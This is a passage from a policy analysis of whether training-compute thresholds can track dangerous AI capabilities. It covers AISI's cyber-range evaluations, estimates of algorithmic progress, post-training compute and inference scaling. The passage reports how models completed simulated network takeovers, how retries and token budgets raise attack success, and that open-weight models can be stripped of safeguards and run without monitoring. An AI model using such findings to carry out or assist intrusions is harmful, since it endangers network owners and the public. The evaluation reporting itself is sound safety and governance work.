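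It is less clear how much of the gap comes from training compute. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness, in which case the cause would be a training method, not a shortage of compute. Epoch AI also found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Pretraining compute alone can't explain a difference between two versions of one model. The later training may also have used a lot of compute, and a threshold that counts compute from every stage of training would then reflect some of the change.

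### How AISI measures progress

AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, often before release, uses two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

For the narrow tasks, AISI estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. It allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare old models with new ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

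A length that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The revision therefore raised the estimated growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is hard to say by how much because they solved nearly all of the test's tasks. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

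Training runs were growing and training methods were improving over the same period, and AISI's figures can't separate the two effects.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos in May and Kimi K3 in July.

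| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |

Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete the whole attack 19% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed 52% of the time. Real models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation shows how two models can perform similarly on single tasks and very differently on a whole attack.

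The newer version of Mythos completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested a month earlier. It also completed a harder range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI says that large jumps don't always need a new model. With ten attempts each, chance could account for much of the difference between three successes and six, but less easily for the first success on Cooling Tower.

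The result also depends on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at five to six points each. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and AISI later reported that the newest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

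If users can make an attack more likely to succeed by using more tokens, training compute should matter less. How much less depends on whether small models can use the extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found that models released before November 2025 gained less from a larger token budget than newer ones. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher on general benchmarks at every token budget. The larger of the two gpt-oss models gained more from each extra token on the hardest tests, while the smaller one gained as much or more on some easier ones. He doesn't name any cyber tests, but a 32-step attack is more like the hard tests than the easy ones.

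### The gap between open and closed models

Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them without monitoring. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lag was shorter on narrow tasks than on ranges. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. In Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes this as a sign that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well than their scores suggest. AISI, however, regards the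 ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI also warns against inferring anything about other capabilities from these results. A lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking doesn't imply the same lag in biology, where Reflection AI's comparison showed that open-weight models already score far above experts on questions about pathogens. The lag in months also doesn't measure a difference in compute. An open-weight developer might catch up by using as much compute as the leaders did, or by using much less with better methods, and a compute threshold would identify the model only in the first case.

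Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos first did. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if the true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would also be cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models. On a real network, though, ten noisy attempts might well alert defenders, which the test range did not have.

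### Hardened networks

The main weakness of "The Last Ones" as a guide to real attacks was its lack of defences. AISI had deliberately built an attack path into it, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI spent five months building and securing "Zero Energy", a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted attack path. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

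GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models ran their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or better supporting software might improve them.

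Other features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections, and no human team was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

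OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI bases its cybersecurity levels, like its biological ones, on what a model can do, not on training compute. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had applied that level to a model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level up, "Critical".

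Those two decisions were seven months apart. If the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, they grew only about two and a half times in that period, much less than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. At that rate, a High-level model and a Critical-level model could easily fall on the same side of any threshold a government had chosen in advance.

### Where scale matters most

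Scale probably predicts the ability to build exploits for difficult flaws better than it predicts other parts of an attack. Small models recognise some flaws about as well as large ones when given the relevant code, and a persistent user can sometimes complete a long attack with a weaker model by paying for more attempts. No similar workaround has yet brought an open-weight model to the top of *ExploitBench*. The evidence for this link would be much stronger if the leading developers published their training compute. At present, models classed as large-scale are partly just those made by Anthropic or OpenAI, which may also have better data and training methods.

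An attacker doesn't always need a new exploit, however. Many organisations, possibly including hospitals or water companies, run old software with flaws for which working exploits already exist. To attack one of them, a model mostly has to find such a flaw and continue the attack, as Kimi K3 did once in ten attempts. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to identify models that threaten well-defended networks than models that would let many more people attack badly defended networks.

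## How the compute needed for a given capability falls over time

Training a model that can exploit difficult flaws may take a very large amount of compute today, but later developers will probably need less. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. A legal compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, so how long it covers the models it was written for depends largely on the rate of algorithmic progress.

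### Where the savings come from

Some of the saving in compute comes from better network architecture. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a passage one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced them, processes the tokens of a passage together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that switching to the transformer improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

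Developers also improved their training methods. By the same paper's calculation, the Chinchilla rule of increasing training text in proportion to parameters cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the frontier. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) varied the components of a small transformer one at a time and found that most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together with the move from LSTMs, the improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

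Better training text may matter more than better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a much later open model. They also compared a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a far larger collection that its makers had filtered with a trained classifier. Taken at face value, their result attributes most progress between 2019 and 2024 to data. Gundlach and colleagues point to a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, which suggests a smaller effect from data.

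Distillation can produce much larger savings. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible next token, which contain more information than the actual next token alone. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. In a looser version, the student learns from text the teacher writes. Microsoft used GPT-4o this way for its phi-4 model, and generating the text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget.

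The training compute counted for a distilled model usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model, which overstates the reduction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that distillation lowers the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't make new capabilities possible. Because the teacher has to be trained first, a regulator has a chance to notice a capability in a large model before small ones have it.

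### How fast a threshold goes out of date

A simple formula describes the fall:

C(t) = C0 · g^(−t)

C0 is the training compute of the first model to reach some capability, t is the number of years since then, and g is the yearly efficiency factor. If g is 3, the capability takes a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. The compute needed falls tenfold every 1/log₁₀(g) years. The table applies the formula to a capability first reached with 10^26 FLOP, using the published estimates of g.

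| Yearly factor g | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The compute needed for a capability must fall tenfold to go from the American threshold to the European one. This would take about seven months at the fastest rate and slightly more than two years at the slowest, after which the European threshold would no longer cover the capability.

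The fastest rate can't continue for long. After three years at g = 60, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/500 of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### How researchers estimated the rate

The lowest value comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law like the one from the Chinchilla paper, with one change. Each year of progress makes N parameters and D tokens work like larger numbers:

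N_eff = N · e^(ut) and D_eff = D · e^(vt)

Here u and v are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and text. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of g = e^(u+v) a year. Ho and colleagues found that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), so g is about 2.7, which later writers round to 3. Their data cover only pretraining, and they measured how well models predict text, not whether the models can do anything useful.

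*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. Its main method treats a model's score as k log₁₀(C) + q, where q represents the quality of the model's methods and data. The slope k comes from 12 of Meta's Llama models. If q rises by Δq in a year, g = 10^(Δq/k), and the main estimate of g is about 6. This estimate is very sensitive to k, since halving k would square g, raising it from 6 to 36. Epoch AI gives the interval as 2 to 50. The paper also compares models of similar capability more directly, which gives values from 2 to 400 with a median of about 10, but it calls this method "quite unreliable".

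The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced the highest estimates. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) scores models from 2023 to 2025 on an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 57 per year, rounded to 60 in the title, while the median implies a factor of 16. The factors in that average range from about 9 for one capability level to almost 30,000 for another, so the median is probably the safer figure. MIRI's overall guess is a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

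In the comments on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient early models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Two other objections are harder to answer. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on the benchmarks, and newer models reason at length when used, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. In the post's spot check, for example, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it used so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

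The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures how soon a later model matches an earlier one by any means, including distillation and post-training. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, and the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Estimates also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, an easy target makes progress look slow because early models could reach it with a little more compute, while a hard target makes progress look very fast because early models might have needed almost any amount.

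Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the figure from Ho and colleagues alongside a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 based on the falling price of open models. That price reflects the cost of running a model, so the estimate based on it doesn't confirm an estimate about training.

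Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of a factor of 10 for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For a danger that some model already poses, catch-up is the relevant measure, so a regulator would do better to plan around 10 than around 3. But none of these studies measured a hazardous skill. Small models have improved much faster in mathematics than in broad factual knowledge, so the compute needed for virology and for exploit writing may fall at different rates, and either rate may differ from the average of ten benchmarks.

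### Savings that depend on scale

The formula uses the same g for every developer, but some improvements save a larger share of compute at larger scale. Suppose a new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C. If f grows with C, a developer with less compute gains less from the new method.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest loss and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower, better one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only about 20-fold. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic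 scale.

Some of what looks like a steady stream of new inventions may therefore be a few old ideas that help more as training budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. If training budgets stopped rising, measured progress could slow sharply.

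The study extrapolates to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than ten thousand times the compute of its largest experiments. It also stops at 2023 and does not test changes in data, which may be the largest source of savings. Still, Ho and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own trend. It implies a 22,000-fold gain over about nine years, but they never observed one that large, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

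A hobbyist with a few chips is probably further from training a dangerous model than an estimate using g = 10 implies. This is less reassuring for a regulator worried about models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, because developers at that scale already use transformers and train them on plenty of text.

### Who reaches a capability, and when

Better methods also help the developers who are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this in two steps. Hardware converts an investment of i dollars into compute, and algorithms convert the compute into performance p:

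p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. With g = 3, the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year, and a $70 million training run would cost about $4.6 million two years later. Actual prices have fallen at a similar rate. Pilz and colleagues report that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that the company Mosaic claimed to match it two years later for a tenth of the price.

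This has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). A given budget also buys more performance, so the largest spenders move ahead again (the "performance effect").

Suppose three developers have compute budgets of 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and a capability initially takes 10^26 FLOP to reach. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year (g = 10), the second developer reaches it after one year and the third after two. By then, the first developer can do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 10^28 FLOP with the original methods. With g = 3, the second and third developers would need 2.1 and 4.2 years. In practice, the developers with the largest budgets also increase them and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead.

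On this model, most dangerous capabilities first appear in models from the largest spenders and then spread. Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions among specialised models such as AlphaFold, which took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. They also expect the leaders' advantage to matter less when extra performance stops being useful. Helping a novice with laboratory work could be such a case, because advice that is already correct and complete can't be improved much, and cheaper models could eventually match it.

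A capability can also spread without anyone training a new model, which the formula does not account for. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or someone steals them, other people can use the model without paying to train it.

### A threshold that should fall and one that should rise

If a regulator wants to catch every model with one particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as fast as the compute that ability needs. If the regulator wants to watch whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold has to rise with the largest training runs. In symbols, where h is the yearly growth of those runs:

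T_danger(t) = T0 · g^(−t) and T_frontier(t) = T0 · h^t

The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g a year. Suppose one threshold tracks a fixed capability, another tracks the largest runs, and both start at 10^26 FLOP. If g is 3, then after two years the first should be at 1.1 × 10^25 and the second at 2.5 × 10^27, a factor of 225 apart. If g is 10, they would be a factor of 2,500 apart. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long, and one left at 10^26 would be too high for the first and too low for the second.

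Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international ban on training above a compute threshold. He concludes that the threshold would have to fall as methods improve, and that governments would probably also have to restrict research into better methods. He thinks governing by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

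A falling threshold also covers more and more harmless models. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year (g = 10), a dangerous capability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^23 FLOP three years later, a level that more than 200 models have already passed. A rising threshold, such as the moving one Hooker prefers, keeps the list of covered models short by excluding those with older capabilities, just as more people become able to reproduce those capabilities.

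The right kind of threshold for a hazard depends partly on how well defenders can keep up. In cybersecurity, the owners of the strongest models can use them to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. An ability that was alarming last year may therefore do less damage this year, but only where people install the fixes. Biology may favour the attacker much more. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The case for lowering the threshold over time is therefore stronger for biological weapons.

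### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities spread but still want governments to oversee the largest training runs. Their reason is the "critical period" between when a developer discovers a dangerous capability and when malicious people get it. During that time, governments could tighten controls on laboratory equipment, require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and have leading developers build defensive tools. A compute threshold can therefore be worthwhile if it gives warning of the first model with a dangerous capability, even though it will miss later models that reach the same capability with less compute.

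The amount of warning depends on how far other developers are behind the leader. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with 1/r of the leader's compute needs log(r)/log(g) years to match a capability the leader has reached. For r = 10, that is between seven months and two years, depending on g.

The measured lags are near the short end of that range or below it. Kimi K2, which anyone can download, matched GPT-4.5's general capability score five months after GPT-4.5 came out. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tests.

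These lags can't be converted into ratios of compute. With g = 10, five months of progress should reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6, yet Kimi K2 seems to have used roughly a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute. General progress alone would explain that only if g were about 60,000. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which probably explains part of the gap. Another company could have matched GPT-4.5 after the same five months by copying OpenAI's methods and using the same amount of compute, in which case the ratio would have been one. A government can therefore infer from a short lag that it has little time, but not whether the next open-weight model's training compute will be above or below its threshold.

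Companies can fix a good deal of software in a few months, as those in Project Glasswing did with early access to Mythos, but that is a short time to write new rules for laboratory suppliers. The actual warning time could be longer than the gap between two release dates, because a developer above the threshold can report a training run before it starts and test the model before anyone outside the company can use it. It could also be shorter, because developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

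The argument also holds only if the first dangerous model is above the threshold. Pilz and colleagues' prediction is about the companies that spend the most, but a compute threshold usually applies to individual models. OpenAI was among the largest spenders throughout 2025, yet it very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. A threshold between those two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

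## What is added after pretraining and at the time of use

OpenAI could make GPT-5 stronger than GPT-4.5 with less training compute because pretraining was no longer the only good way to make a model more capable. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train pretrained models on reasoning problems and long practical tasks. After deployment, a model can use more computation on each answer, and the software around it can supply tools and keep it working for hours. A training-compute total includes the extra training, which often increases it only slightly, but excludes the computation and software used after deployment.

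### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such additions. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score once it has some enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need compute C′ to reach the same score. Then:

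compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain. Its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (2,000 × 128 × 1,024) ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP

Training Toolformer to use tools took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it. It then outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Pretraining took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and 1.5 × 10^22 for Toolformer, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by at least about 20. On another set of questions the gain was at least 7-fold, and in translation there was no clear gain, even though one of the tools was a translator.

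"At least" assumes that GPT-3 used its compute well. By the Chinchilla rule it had far too many parameters for its training text, so a better-balanced model might have matched Toolformer with less than 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and don't put much confidence in any single one. Most of the enhancements they examined had a gain above 5, including these four:

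| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Agent software for programming | Over 10 on one benchmark | None | About 80 times |
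| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These were add-ons in 2023, and developers have since trained some of them into their models. A tenfold gain is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds, but none of the four would have changed a model's total training compute by as much as 0.1 per cent.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks

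In reasoning training, a model attempts the same problem many times and writes out its working. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce working like that in the high-scoring ones. For an agent task, one attempt might be a long series of commands and edits in a software project. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute into generating the attempts, scoring them, and updating the model. By the usual estimates, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token to write an attempt and another 6N to learn from it.

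Epoch AI, in a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model from late 2024 that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

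The regression in the "Secret Sauce" study gives a rough check on that. It found that each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten per cent more compute would add about 0.03, which would raise a score of 48% to about 49%. To reach 77% by pretraining alone, OpenAI would have needed about 40 times the compute. (That study used a different test, so 40 is only an order of magnitude.)

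The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, although SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry analysis, also reports that it did and that OpenAI kept the same base for o3 and the GPT-5 series. The o1 scores also come from its high setting, where the model reasons at length before it answers, so some of the improvement comes from inference compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better documented case of gains from relatively little compute. Its score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

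The returns will probably not stay this high. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computation it takes. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning on a difficult agent task, it may write a million tokens and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Ord puts the information per FLOP at around a millionth of what pretraining provides.

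This is compatible with the o1 result if the first rounds of reinforcement learning mostly teach a model to use knowledge it already has, which may not take much information. Later rounds would then need much more compute for each improvement. xAI reportedly used as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining, about 10^26 FLOP, and Ord sees no significant improvement from it. A training-compute total counts all these operations equally, so it may understate the capabilities of a model that has just had its first reasoning training and overstate those of a model that has had a great deal.

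### The share of compute that post-training takes

When o1 came out, reinforcement learning was a small part of most training budgets. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute. At that rate, if pretraining compute had stayed constant, compute for reasoning training would have grown from 1% of it to 100% in six to ten months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the whole training budget.

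Some developers have published figures on how much of their training compute they use after pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage of training, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a rough figure for a later model. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, claims much higher shares for its coding models.

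| Model | Date | Post-training relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 20% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 100%, reportedly |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% |

The last figure follows from Cursor's statement that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. It is weak evidence about the frontier companies, because Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot had already pretrained, and so would naturally spend most of its own compute on other things. How OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute isn't public.

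Research has not settled how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% of the total as its experimental models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the ideal share first rises with the compute budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Neither study approaches the scale of a frontier training run, but both suggest that a rule counting only pretraining compute would now miss a substantial part of the total.

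### Compute spent on each answer

A user can spend more inference compute by letting a model reason for longer or by running it many times and choosing the best result. The trade-off with training compute can be written as a simple formula. If multiplying inference compute by k is worth multiplying training compute by k^a, then a model trained with C performs like one trained with:

C_equivalent = C · k^a

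Published estimates of *a* vary. Ord cites work suggesting that ten times the inference compute is worth between 3 and 10 times the pretraining compute, which puts *a* between about 0.5 and 1. In another essay, *How well does RL scale*, he uses a rate of 1,000 times the inference for 100 times the training, which makes *a* about 0.67. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to perform like one trained with 10^26, it would need 100 times the inference compute if *a* is 1, 1,000 times if *a* is 0.67, and about 16,000 times if ten times the inference is worth only 3 times the pretraining.

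Those factors are large, but they multiply the compute for a single answer, which is very small. Trinity Large has 13 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 2.6 × 10^10 operations. AISI found that the newest models were still improving at cyberattacks with a budget of about a hundred million tokens. Running Trinity Large for that many tokens would take 2.6 × 10^18 operations, or two millionths of the compute used to train it.

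The formula also stops holding at some point, because performance often levels off after inference compute has risen a few hundredfold or a few thousandfold. How soon that happens depends partly on whether anyone can tell a good answer from a bad one, since repeated attempts may eventually include a correct solution that the user still has to find. Someone attacking a computer can run each exploit to see whether it works, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to learn that it failed, and then not know why. Extra inference should therefore undermine a compute threshold sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, at least for the laboratory parts of the work.

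Developers can also plan for heavy inference when they design a model. A model with a quarter of the parameters and four times the training text takes the same compute to train but a quarter as much to generate each token, so a user can make four attempts with the compute the larger model needs for one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that a developer who expects users to make many attempts should train a much smaller model on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Two models with the same training compute could therefore perform considerably differently on the same inference budget. The paper's direct tests used small models, and its results for 10^25 FLOP are extrapolations.

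### Ord's analysis

Ord worked out the consequences of inference scaling for governance in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and revised the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025). He argues that these consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference compute to serve customers or to train the next model.

If the extra inference compute is used to serve customers, the first very capable systems will be expensive to run, and a company will be able to run fewer copies of them. Stealing a model's weights becomes less attractive to anyone who wants to offer the model at scale, because the thief still has to pay for inference. Ord makes an exception for misuse. Someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks and can afford to spend a lot on each, so more models become good enough for that purpose.

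The same reasoning applies to training-compute thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. That implies a = 0.75, well within the published range. He expects problems to arise first when people use very large multiples, perhaps 100,000 times, on a few important tasks. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much inference compute as o1-mini.

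Companies can instead use inference compute in training. They can have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The final network had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, roughly the level of a professional, when it did not. Nobody has shown that the cycle works as well for language models. If it did, the computation would count toward a training compute threshold, but outsiders might not learn how capable a company's internal models had become.

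Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon thresholds, since models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable. He suggests testing models with generous inference budgets. He also raises the option of a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to make use of a lot of inference, but worries that it would make the rules less clear.

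*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU's AI Act, the US executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none of them attached an obligation to inference. Three instruments are a small sample, and the US order has been revoked. Ord points out that the code of practice accompanying the EU's Act does call on developers to take inference compute into account. That provision affects how developers assess models the rules already cover, but it doesn't extend the rules to models below the threshold.

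### Tools and software around the model

The software that turns a model into an agent is often called scaffolding. It passes the model's output to tools, returns the results to the model, stores notes, and prompts the model again until the job is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code is an example. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with tools than without them, with no additional training.

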